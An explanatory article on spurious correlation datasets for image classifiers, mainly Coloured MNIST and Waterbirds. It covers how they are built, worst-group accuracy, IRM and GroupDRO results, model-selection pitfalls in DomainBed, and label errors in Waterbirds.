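# Spurious correlation datasets in computer vision and their realism

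## What a spurious correlation dataset is and what it measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", to a picture. It learns from labelled examples to use any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label, whether or not that pattern has anything to do with the animal. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, green pixels predict "cow" almost as well as the cow's shape does, and a classifier that relies on green pixels will mislabel a cow at the beach.

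A spurious correlation dataset deliberately reproduces this situation. In its training images, an attribute that does not define the class predicts the label, but in its test images the attribute no longer does. Researchers use such datasets to measure how much a classifier relies on the attribute and to compare methods for preventing that reliance. The best-known ones are several years old and still in use. For example, *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) evaluates its method on Coloured MNIST (handwritten digits with a colour tied to the label), Waterbirds (bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds), CelebA (celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender) and Spawrious (computer-generated pictures of dogs in different landscapes).

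### Core features, spurious attributes and groups

The *core feature* is the part of an image that defines its class. A *spurious attribute* is a property that predicts the label in the training data without defining the class. In Waterbirds the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious attribute. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious attribute. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their performance, as rules that score well on test images from the same source as the training images but fail on images from a different source.

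Each combination of class and attribute value is a *group*, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. *Minority groups* go against the training correlation and are therefore rare. *Correlation strength* is the share of training images in which the attribute agrees with the label. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) includes the extreme case of 100%, where the training data contain no minority groups and the shortcut fits the training labels as well as the intended rule does.

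The word "spurious" has a narrower meaning in statistics, where it describes a correlation that is not causal and arises by chance or through a third variable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) classifies 287 machine learning papers by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious. The most common reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to unseen data (126 papers), followed by its being irrelevant to the task (104), socially harmful (80) or unlike human judgement (53). Only 12 papers gave a causal definition. These reasons can conflict. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet it is stable and a model could use it to predict tides. It is not spurious under the definition in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al.,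 2019), which covers only correlations that we do not expect to hold in the future as they held in the past. Image datasets apply this definition by breaking the correlation at test time.

The builders still choose which attribute's correlation with the label to break. Bell and Wang give the example of a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, in which a person poses with a freshly caught tench. Only the fish's pixels count as relevant, because the list of classes includes "tench" but not "angler". Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that a model can come to rely on other correlations while a method reduces its reliance on the labelled one. A good score therefore suggests that the model does not rely on the one named attribute, but little more than that.

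### Worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Every image $x_i$, with its label $y_i$, has the same weight in this average, so a rare group contributes little to it. Average test accuracy has the same weakness. The usual remedy is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model $f$ does worst:

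$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups, $n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$, and the bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Ye and colleagues define the measure in the same way, but their formula prints "≠" where it needs "=". GroupDRO, a method from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), applies the same idea to training by minimising the loss of the group with the highest loss. This requires a group label on every training image.

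An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels, with a correlation strength of 95% between animal and background, and the test set has the same proportions. One classifier uses only the background. A second uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time on any background. A third uses both shape and background.

| Group | Training images | Background only | Shape only | Both |
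|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Camels on sand | 950 | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **95%** | **90%** | **97%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **0%** | **90%** | **60%** |

The shape classifier ranks last by average accuracy, behind a program that cannot tell a cow from a camel, but first by worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy also depends on the make-up of the test set. The background classifier would score 50% on a test set with four equal groups and 0% on one with the correlation fully reversed, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% on all of these test sets.

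The last column resembles what real networks do. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group test accuracy for a network trained with ERM. The network classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones, and failed only on new images. A spurious correlation dataset therefore needs minority groups in its test set, because training errors alone can't reveal this failure.

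The worst group is usually a minority group, but not always. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that the dataset determines the minority group, while the worst group depends on the method being tested. A method that overcorrects could perform worst on cows on grass, which is a majority group.

Besides correlation strength, the score depends on how easily the model can learn the attribute and how easily it can learn the class itself, according to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024). A network that receives only greyscale images cannot exploit the colours of Coloured MNIST, however strongly they correlate with the labels. Worst-group accuracy therefore measures the model and the dataset together. Bell and colleagues also require, as a minimum, that a model trained with ERM do clearly worse on some groups of a useful benchmark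 than on others, since otherwise there is no failure for a method to correct.

### Why natural photographs are not enough

The cow example has a basis in real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. It tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence, but its five most confident tags for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues then used cows and camels in a thought experiment. If photographs already contain such correlations, it is reasonable to ask why researchers should create more.

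Ordinary testing doesn't expose the problem, because developers usually split one collection of photographs at random into a training set and a test set. If 95% of the cows in the training set stand on grass, about 95% in the test set do too, and the background rule is still right about 95% of the time. Developers can't compute accuracy by group either, because nobody has recorded what each animal stands on. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled the data so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers, which discarded the information about which patterns change from one writer to the next. More data from the same source would not help, because about 95% of the cows would still stand on grass.

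Sometimes people discover a shortcut by luck. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. The problem became apparent when the network was used on scans from hospitals outside the training data.

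Metadata can also be used to do this systematically. Beery and colleagues trained a network on photographs taken at some locations by camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals set off by moving past. The network misclassified 19.06% of pictures that the same cameras took on other days and 41.04% of pictures from new locations. Testing only at the old locations would have underestimated the error at new ones by more than half. But a new location changes the lighting and camera position as well as the background, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% at old locations and 19.56% at new ones, but the error at new locations was then 140% higher than at old ones, up from 115% higher with full pictures.

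A constructed dataset isolates one attribute and lets researchers vary how strongly it correlates with the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, divided MNIST into low and high digits and attached a number to each image to stand in for a background colour. They raised the correlation between this number and the label in the training data in steps from none to perfect, and tested with the correlation fully reversed. Accuracy fell as the training correlation rose, even though the digits alone were enough to separate the two classes. Found photographs don't allow so clean an experiment, because researchers can't control how often cows, for example, were photographed on grass.

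### Ways to produce the correlation

*Painting* gives researchers the most control but makes the images less realistic. In Coloured MNIST, they colour each digit according to its label, choose how strongly colour and label correlate, and change nothing else in the image. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) calls the dataset over-simplistic because a flat colour lacks the complexity of a natural background.

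*Pasting*, as in Waterbirds, keeps that complexity by combining a real bird with a real scene, and researchers still decide how often each combination occurs. But it loses the natural relation between the two, because the bird was never in that place and its size, lighting and outline may not fit.

*Generating* the whole picture removes the visible seam. For Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues filled in a text template with a dog breed, a coat colour, a pose, a place and a time of day, and a text-to-image model drew the picture. Researchers can request any combination in any quantity, but they don't fully control what the model draws, and it sometimes left out the dog. The team therefore ran a captioning program over the results and kept only pictures whose captions contained the important keywords, though a caption containing the word "dog" does not confirm the breed.

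*Using annotations* requires no changes to the photographs. CelebA comes with labels for facial attributes, so researchers can take hair colour as the class and gender as the spurious attribute, then use the labels to form the groups. They are limited to the correlations already in the collection, where several attributes tend to vary together. *DDB* (2025) notes that most of the blond people in CelebA are women with long hair, so when a classifier fails on blond men, hair length may be as much the cause as gender.

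*Selecting by metadata* also uses untouched photographs and picks them by recorded context to create a correlation. In one subset of MetaShift, described in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), the training images show cats with beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves. The test removes the correlation but also introduces an unfamiliar setting, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy.

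### Three meanings of "realistic"

Researchers who call a dataset realistic may mean that *the images look real*. Lynch and colleagues put photo-realism first among their requirements because common network designs are known to perform poorly on cartoons and corrupted images. A low score on such images may therefore be due to their unusual appearance rather than to shortcuts.

They may also mean that *the correlation occurs in the world*. Waterbirds meets this standard even though its pictures are composites, because ducks do keep to water. Spawrious has pictures that resemble photographs, but in one of its training sets 97% of the bulldogs are in a jungle. A correlation that occurs in the world may be worth using. Ye and colleagues therefore doubt that removing every spurious correlation is a good strategy, since grass is a helpful clue that an animal is a cow. On a farm where 95% of the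 cows stand on grass, a classifier that uses the background may make fewer mistakes overall than one that doesn't. Worst-group accuracy is designed not to depend on those proportions, so it suits users who can't accept failure on the rare group better than it suits others.

In the most demanding sense of realism, *results carry over to deployment*, so a method that does better on the dataset also helps on the data that users will meet. Neither of the other kinds guarantees this. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arose in practice, such as a change of hospital or camera trap, and chose the splits and metrics with experts in each field. They value synthetic datasets for controlled experiments but argue that robustness to synthetic shifts need not transfer to real ones. The earlier findings they cite are mixed. Training on artificially blurred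 images improved accuracy on photographs with real blur, but a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently harmed it on satellite images.

Transfer to real images therefore has to be tested separately. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) notes that its gains on synthetic composites do not establish robustness on real images, and it also tests the method on CounterAnimal, a set of natural photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. It reports that the gains persisted on two tasks, each distinguishing one kind of bird from another.

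## Handwritten digits with colour added

Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST to test their training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The dataset is simple enough that researchers can work out by hand which rule a classifier should learn and what score that rule should get, then compare the answers with what networks do.

### Construction

The dataset starts from MNIST's greyscale digits. Arjovsky and colleagues process each image in three steps:

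1. They assign a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. They flip this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label. The picture stays the same, so about a quarter of the images end up with a label that doesn't fit their shape.
3. They copy the final label into a colour code, flip the code with probability $p$, and colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

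The value of $p$ depends on the *environment*, a portion of the data that shares one set of conditions. It is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. The correlation strength is therefore 80% and 90% in the two training environments, but the colour agrees with the label in only 10% of test images. Most test images belong to groups that were minority groups in training.

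The order of the steps matters because the colour depends on the label after the flip. For example, a handwritten 3 has the preliminary label 0. If step 2 changes that to 1, step 3 will usually colour the digit red, so its colour predicts its label better than its shape does.

### Why ordinary training should follow colour

A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. One that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. A classifier trained with ERM could use both shape and colour, so its accuracy depends on which one it follows when they disagree.

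A disagreement has two possible causes. Either step 2 flipped the label and step 3 left the colour alone, so the colour is right, or step 3 flipped the colour and step 2 left the label alone, so the shape is right. The odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{colour right})}{P(\text{shape right})} = \frac{0.25\,(1-p)}{0.75\,p}$$

When shape and colour disagree, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of colour at $p = 0.1$ and 4 to 3 at $p = 0.2$. Pooling the two environments gives an average $p$ of 0.15 and odds of about 1.9 to 1. The most accurate rule for the training data is therefore to follow colour every time. Shape can change the classifier's confidence but not its predicted label.

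Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method. The first two rows below are calculated and the rest are their measurements.

| Rule or model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM behaved roughly as the calculation predicts. Its training accuracy was above 85%, which no rule based only on colour and digit class could achieve on average, so the network had probably memorised some images along with their flipped labels.

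The greyscale model did better than IRM on the test set. Anyone who knows that colour is the spurious attribute can remove it, so Coloured MNIST is useful only for testing whether a method can identify the spurious attribute without that information.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The only extra information IRM receives is which environment each training image came from. This is enough in principle, because the relationship between colour and class differs between the training environments. A red digit has an 80% probability of belonging to class 1 in one environment and 90% in the other, while a digit from 5 to 9 has a 75% probability in both.

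IRM searches for a representation of the image (the numbers a network computes before its final decision) for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. A representation of shape meets this condition, but a representation of colour doesn't, because the right level of confidence in "red means 1" differs between environments.

Solving this problem exactly is hard, because each candidate representation requires a search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

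$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in training environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the network's output, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether scaling all outputs up or down slightly would reduce the loss in that environment. It is zero when the network's overall confidence is right for that environment. $\lambda$ sets how heavily a nonzero gradient is penalised.

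Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a method could in principle do equally well on Coloured MNIST without this idea, by matching the distribution of features within each class across environments. This would work only because the mix of digits is the same in all three environments.

### Tuning without the test environment

IRM's result on Coloured MNIST depends largely on hyperparameters that training does not set, such as $\lambda$. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily. For IRM, they drew hyperparameters at random and kept those with the highest minimum accuracy across the environments, including the test environment. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a later method, reports that the search ran for 50 trials and lists the selected values, including a $\lambda$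 of about 91,257. The 67% therefore shows that good hyperparameters exist, but a user without labelled images from the test environment would still have to find them.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined this problem with DomainBed, a software testbed that runs many methods under the same conditions. Both had also co-written the IRM paper. They compared fourteen methods, including ERM, on Coloured MNIST and six other datasets, and found that no method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. For each method, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose among the resulting models in three ways. They repeated the whole study three times. The table gives the mean accuracy in the environment with reversed colours.

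| Basis for choosing the model | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| A training environment left out of training | 10.0% | 23.1% |
| Images from the test environment | 28.7% | 58.5% |

With the first criterion, all fourteen methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5%, the same as the colour rule. As calculated earlier, a model that follows colour is right about 85% of the time on held-out images from the training environments, while one that follows shape is right at most about 75% of the time. Choosing the more accurate model therefore means rejecting the one that would work at test, and trying more settings would not change that.

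The second criterion has a similar flaw, because colour still predicts the label well in the held-out training environment. IRM's apparent improvement, to 23.1%, has a standard error of 10.7 points. Two runs at about 10% and one at about 49%, which is no better than guessing, would produce these figures. In the first version of the study, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), IRM scored 10.0% on this criterion, while another method, MMD, scored 22.8% with a standard error of 10.5 points. In the final version, MMD scored 9.9%. Because the apparent gain moved from MMD to IRM between versions, it was probably luck.

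IRM has a large advantage only under the third criterion, which requires labelled test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include this criterion for comparison and say that it is not a valid way to run a benchmark.

DomainBed's headline figure for ERM on this dataset, 51.5% with the first criterion, can be mistaken for guessing because it averages three very different scores: 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%. Each score comes from an experiment with a different test environment. In the two experiments with high scores, the training data included the reversed environment, which almost cancelled the colour correlation of the other training environment. Colour agreed with the label in 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so there was little or no shortcut to learn. This dataset is a clear example of the more general argument by Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence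 (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, that averages over environments can hide the worst case.

Although these criteria fail, the training environments may still contain enough information to choose a good model. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) proposes a rule that also uses only training environments but minimises a purpose-built objective instead of maximising validation accuracy. In tests with 12 of DomainBed's algorithms, this rule consistently selected better models on Coloured MNIST than the first criterion.

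### What the label noise does

The 25% of flipped labels may look like a minor complication, but the whole argument for following colour depends on them. If $\alpha$ is the probability of a label flip, the odds in favour of colour become

$$\frac{\alpha\,(1-p)}{(1-\alpha)\,p}$$

and they exceed 1 exactly when $\alpha > p$. Colour wins in Coloured MNIST because 25% is more than 10% and 20%. Without label noise, shape is always right, and the most accurate rule ignores colour however strong the correlation is, as long as it isn't perfect.

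Training can still fail when shape alone provides enough information to predict the label, as it did in the noise-free digit experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues. They distinguish this failure from the one in Coloured MNIST, where shape does not provide enough information and a classifier has to use the spurious attribute to maximise training accuracy. In the noise-free case, the failure must come from how the network learns from the data. A method that fixes one of these problems may not fix the other.

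The two cases also correspond to different real tasks. Coloured MNIST is a poor model of the cow on the beach, because a digit's shape points to the wrong label a quarter of the time and a cow's shape does not. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss the difference in a dialogue at the end of their paper. When people label pictures by eye, the picture nearly determines the label, and ERM has a good chance of success. But if the picture is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy, the picture may not determine the label. Coloured MNIST is closer to the X-ray, since even a perfect reading of the digit leaves the label uncertain.

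### Counterexamples to IRM on altered versions

Kamath and colleagues changed the noise levels and found a case in which IRM's approximation should do worse than ERM. They reduced the task to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, so they could calculate the best solution instead of training a network. They set the label noise to 10% and the colour-flip rates to 20% and 25% in the two training environments. Shape now predicts the label better than colour does in training, and a colour-flip rate of 90% again reverses the colour correlation at test.

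They compared ERM with both the exact form of IRM and the "linear" form that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows. Outputs run from −1 to 1, where the sign gives the class and the size gives the confidence. The table gives the output in favour of the class that the shape indicates, and the squared-error loss at test.

| Method | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if colour disagrees | Test loss |
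|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores colour, as intended. The linear form depends on colour even more than ERM does. Its solution has zero gradient in both training environments, but this condition only tests whether multiplying all outputs by the same number could reduce the loss. That is weaker than requiring each output to mean the same thing in every environment, and it allows two extra solutions that use colour. One of them fits the training data better than the shape rule does, so the method selects it. Adding training environments doesn't help if their colour-flip rates stay below 28%.

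The failure in this example affects only confidence. All three methods predict the class that the shape indicates, so they are equally accurate. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a matching version of Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although IRMv1 should have been worse according to the calculation. The predicted failure was clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately.

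They also reran the original task with 100 random choices of settings, without using test data to select a model. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage in the original paper did not come only from tuning. But the model with the best training objective did notably worse on the test data than a model that always outputs zero.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a simpler failure. On a version of Coloured MNIST with two colours per label, IRM, run with its original code, never did better than ERM, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. The paper divided the training data into environments in two ways. In one, each label had a single fixed colour within an environment. In the other, both colours of each label appeared in both environments, in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. If the two labels had no colours in common, as the description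 suggests, each colour pointed to the same label in every training environment, so IRM had no variation from which to learn that colour was spurious.

### Other digit datasets with one shortcut

Many variants of Coloured MNIST have no label noise. A common type keeps the ten digits as ten classes, gives each its own colour, and applies the matching colour to 95% to 99.5% of the training images. At 99.5%, only about 300 of MNIST's 60,000 training images break the correlation. Shape determines the label, so these datasets test the second kind of failure, in which a network relies on colour even though shape would be enough. They also don't need separate training environments, so they suit methods that aren't told where an image came from.

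Other versions replace the flat colour with a texture or a photograph behind the digit. The shortcut is then a more complex pattern, and converting the image to greyscale no longer removes it.

In MNIST–CIFAR pairs, the digit is the shortcut instead of the feature that defines the class. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph of an animal or vehicle from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The object in the photograph defines the class, but in training the digit also predicts the label. The design relies on the digit being much easier to learn than the object. According to the theory that Nagarajan and colleagues describe for such tests, gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks, tends to produce networks that rely on the simpler of two features when both predict the label perfectly.

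### Familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

With photographic backgrounds, the background in a test image can be one that appeared with a different digit in training or one that never appeared in training. Both break the correlation, but a new background also makes the image unfamiliar to the network, a problem that does not arise with red and green.

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, covers separate tests for reassigned backgrounds and new ones. Hidayat cut digits out of CIFAR-10 photographs as black silhouettes and gave each digit class its own set of $N$ photographs, so the background always predicted the label in training. One test paired these photographs with different digits, and Hidayat also recorded how often the network predicted the digit that the background had been paired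 with in training. The other test used photographs that had not appeared in training.

Using more backgrounds per digit makes the shortcut harder to learn, even though the correlation strength stays at 100%. With very few backgrounds per digit, a small network followed the background almost every time. With eight, it correctly classified 71.3% of the images with reassigned backgrounds and followed the background in 26.9%. With 32 or more, its accuracy was above 91%. The same network reached about 94% when Hidayat removed the backgrounds, so it could recognise the digits from their silhouettes alone.

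The choice of test changed the conclusion about a possible remedy. Hidayat trained eight networks independently and averaged their predictions, a technique known as a deep ensemble. These are the results with four backgrounds per digit:

| Test backgrounds | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, reassigned to other digits | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| Never seen in training | 45.7% | 67.6% |

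The ensemble appears to help substantially on unseen backgrounds but barely helps on reassigned ones. This is probably because a familiar background leads all eight networks to the same wrong digit, whereas an unfamiliar one leads them to different errors, which partly cancel out in the average. Hidayat cautions that the two scores are not directly comparable, because the test with unseen backgrounds changes the kind of background as well as breaking the correlation, and bases the conclusions about shortcuts mainly on the test with reassigned backgrounds.

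Even on that test, the results depended on the loss function and the size of the network. With eight backgrounds per digit, an ensemble of networks trained with a squared-error loss raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. But a single network trained with cross-entropy, the more common choice for classification, scored 33.1 points lower than its squared-error counterpart. Two larger networks reached only 13.0% and 26.6%, perhaps because they had enough capacity to memorise which background went with which digit. Hidayat left out runs of the larger networks that had failed to learn the original task, which may have biased the comparison. Hidayat also did not test whether any of the results hold on more realistic datasets.

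## Birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds

Waterbirds replaces the digits in Coloured MNIST with photographed birds and the colours with photographed landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset to test GroupDRO. Unlike Coloured MNIST, it has no deliberate label noise, although some of its labels are wrong.

### Construction

The birds come from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a mask that marks which pixels belong to the bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. Sagawa and colleagues combined them in three steps:

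1. They sorted the species into two classes. Seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon) became waterbirds. All other species became landbirds.
2. They cut each bird out of its photograph along the mask.
3. They pasted it onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class got the matching kind of scene.

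They kept CUB's own division into training and test photographs and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs as a validation set, which they used to choose hyperparameters. *SAGE* (2026) lists the resulting groups:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
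| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| **Total** | **4,795** | **1,199** | **5,794** |

In the training set, 5% of the birds in each class appear on the mismatched background. There are more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so 184 images show landbirds on water and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

### Balanced backgrounds in validation and test

In the validation and test sets, half of each class is on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues did this to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. If the test set had the same 95% correlation as the training set, it would contain only about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. For a model with a true accuracy of 60% on that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 6 points with 64 images, compared with 1.9 points with 642.

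As a result, the training and test sets have different distributions. To estimate average accuracy under the training distribution, Sagawa and colleagues measure accuracy in each test group and weight it by the group's share of the training set. Average accuracies from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers weight the groups the same way.

The balanced validation set also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where a random split would keep the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a skewed validation set could make tuning harder and noisier. They balanced theirs to get stable hyperparameters for comparing training methods.

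Some later methods, such as deep feature reweighting (DFR), learn from the validation images directly. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes DFR as retraining only the last layer of a network on group-balanced validation data. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Garg and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% for DFR and 90.7% for GroupDRO, both taken from earlier papers. DFR's small lead may therefore be partly due to the extra examples of the rarest group.

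Not every paper uses the same split. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists a validation set with 898 landbirds on land, 47 on water, 13 waterbirds on land and 241 on water, which keeps the 95% correlation. Its training and validation sets together contain the same number of birds of each class as those in *SAGE*, so the class labels are probably the same and only the random split and the backgrounds differ. But in a group of 13 images, one prediction changes the group's accuracy by 7.7 points, versus 0.75 points in a group of 133.

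### Original results

Sagawa and colleagues started with a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and first trained it until it classified every training image correctly. At that point the loss is close to zero in every group, including the worst one, so there is little left for GroupDRO to reduce. They therefore tried two ways to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly: a strong penalty on large weights (an $\ell_2$ penalty), and stopping after a single pass through the data. The table gives test accuracies. Its last row comes from a wider search over penalties and stopping times, in which they kept the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

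| Training | ERM average | ERM worst group | GroupDRO average | GroupDRO worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until every training image is correct | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Wider search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The two restrictions helped GroupDRO but harmed ERM. A network that can't fit every image will misclassify some, and ERM gets the lowest average loss when those errors fall on a small group. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training images. Concentrating errors in a small group doesn't lower GroupDRO's objective, which depends on whichever group has the highest loss.

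Sagawa and colleagues also corrected for the fact that small groups are easier to overfit. In their GroupDRO model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. They therefore added a term to each group's training loss $\hat{L}_g$ that grows as the group gets smaller:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left( \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

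Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a hyperparameter. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training continues to prioritise the small group even after its training loss falls below that of the other groups. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

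Sagawa and colleagues came close to this result with a simpler method, drawing training images from all four groups equally often. Each image of a waterbird on land therefore appeared about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land, and worst-group accuracy reached 88.0%.

### Landbirds labelled as waterbirds

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some landbirds had the label "waterbird" and attributed this to similar species names. They did not name the species, but a more recent dataset points to three of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built this dataset, a test set modelled on Waterbirds, from the same CUB photographs for *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. Its table of habitats lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds, although none is a seabird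 or a waterfowl. It lists the Green-tailed Towhee as a landbird.

The likely cause is a search for "tern" in the species names, which would also match "eastern" and "western". This would explain why the table separates the two towhees. Neither paper confirms it, and the explanation assumes that Wang and colleagues took their labels from Waterbirds.

If these are the three species, they account for about 87 of the 1,284 test images labelled as waterbirds, since CUB has about 29 test photographs per species. About 43 of these are on land, or 7% of the group that usually determines the score. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would be marked wrong on all of these and score about 93% on that group. The best published scores are close to this figure. It is not a strict limit, because the training labels contain the same mistake, so a network can learn to label a meadowlark as a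 waterbird.

These errors probably matter most for methods that emphasise rare groups. By the same estimate, three or four of the 56 training images in the "waterbirds on land" group actually show landbirds in a forest. GroupDRO and balanced sampling give these mislabelled images far more weight than ERM does. The images look like ordinary landbirds on land, so a network has to memorise the species or the individual picture to fit their labels.

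### Species errors inherited from CUB

About 4% of CUB photographs are labeled with the wrong species, according to a check by Van Horn and colleagues cited in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2020). Anderson and colleagues used the corrected labels to make a cleaned version, CUB++, and removed 252 photographs of birds that belonged to none of the 200 species. All the methods they tested scored 2 to 3% higher on CUB++ than on CUB.

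That improvement was in naming the exact species, so it does not carry over directly to Waterbirds, where a species error matters only if it moves a bird between the waterbird and landbird classes. Mistaking one tern for another, for example, has no effect. Even if the wrong labels were spread at random over all species, only about 3% of the birds labelled as waterbirds would really be landbirds. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to confuse species that look alike, and these often belong to the same class.

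### Other birds in the background

The Places photographs used as backgrounds may already contain birds. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found images labelled "landbird" that showed both a landbird and a waterbird, and removed them by hand. A network that classifies such an image as "waterbird" may have recognised the waterbird, but the answer counts as an error, and researchers would probably attribute it to the background shortcut.

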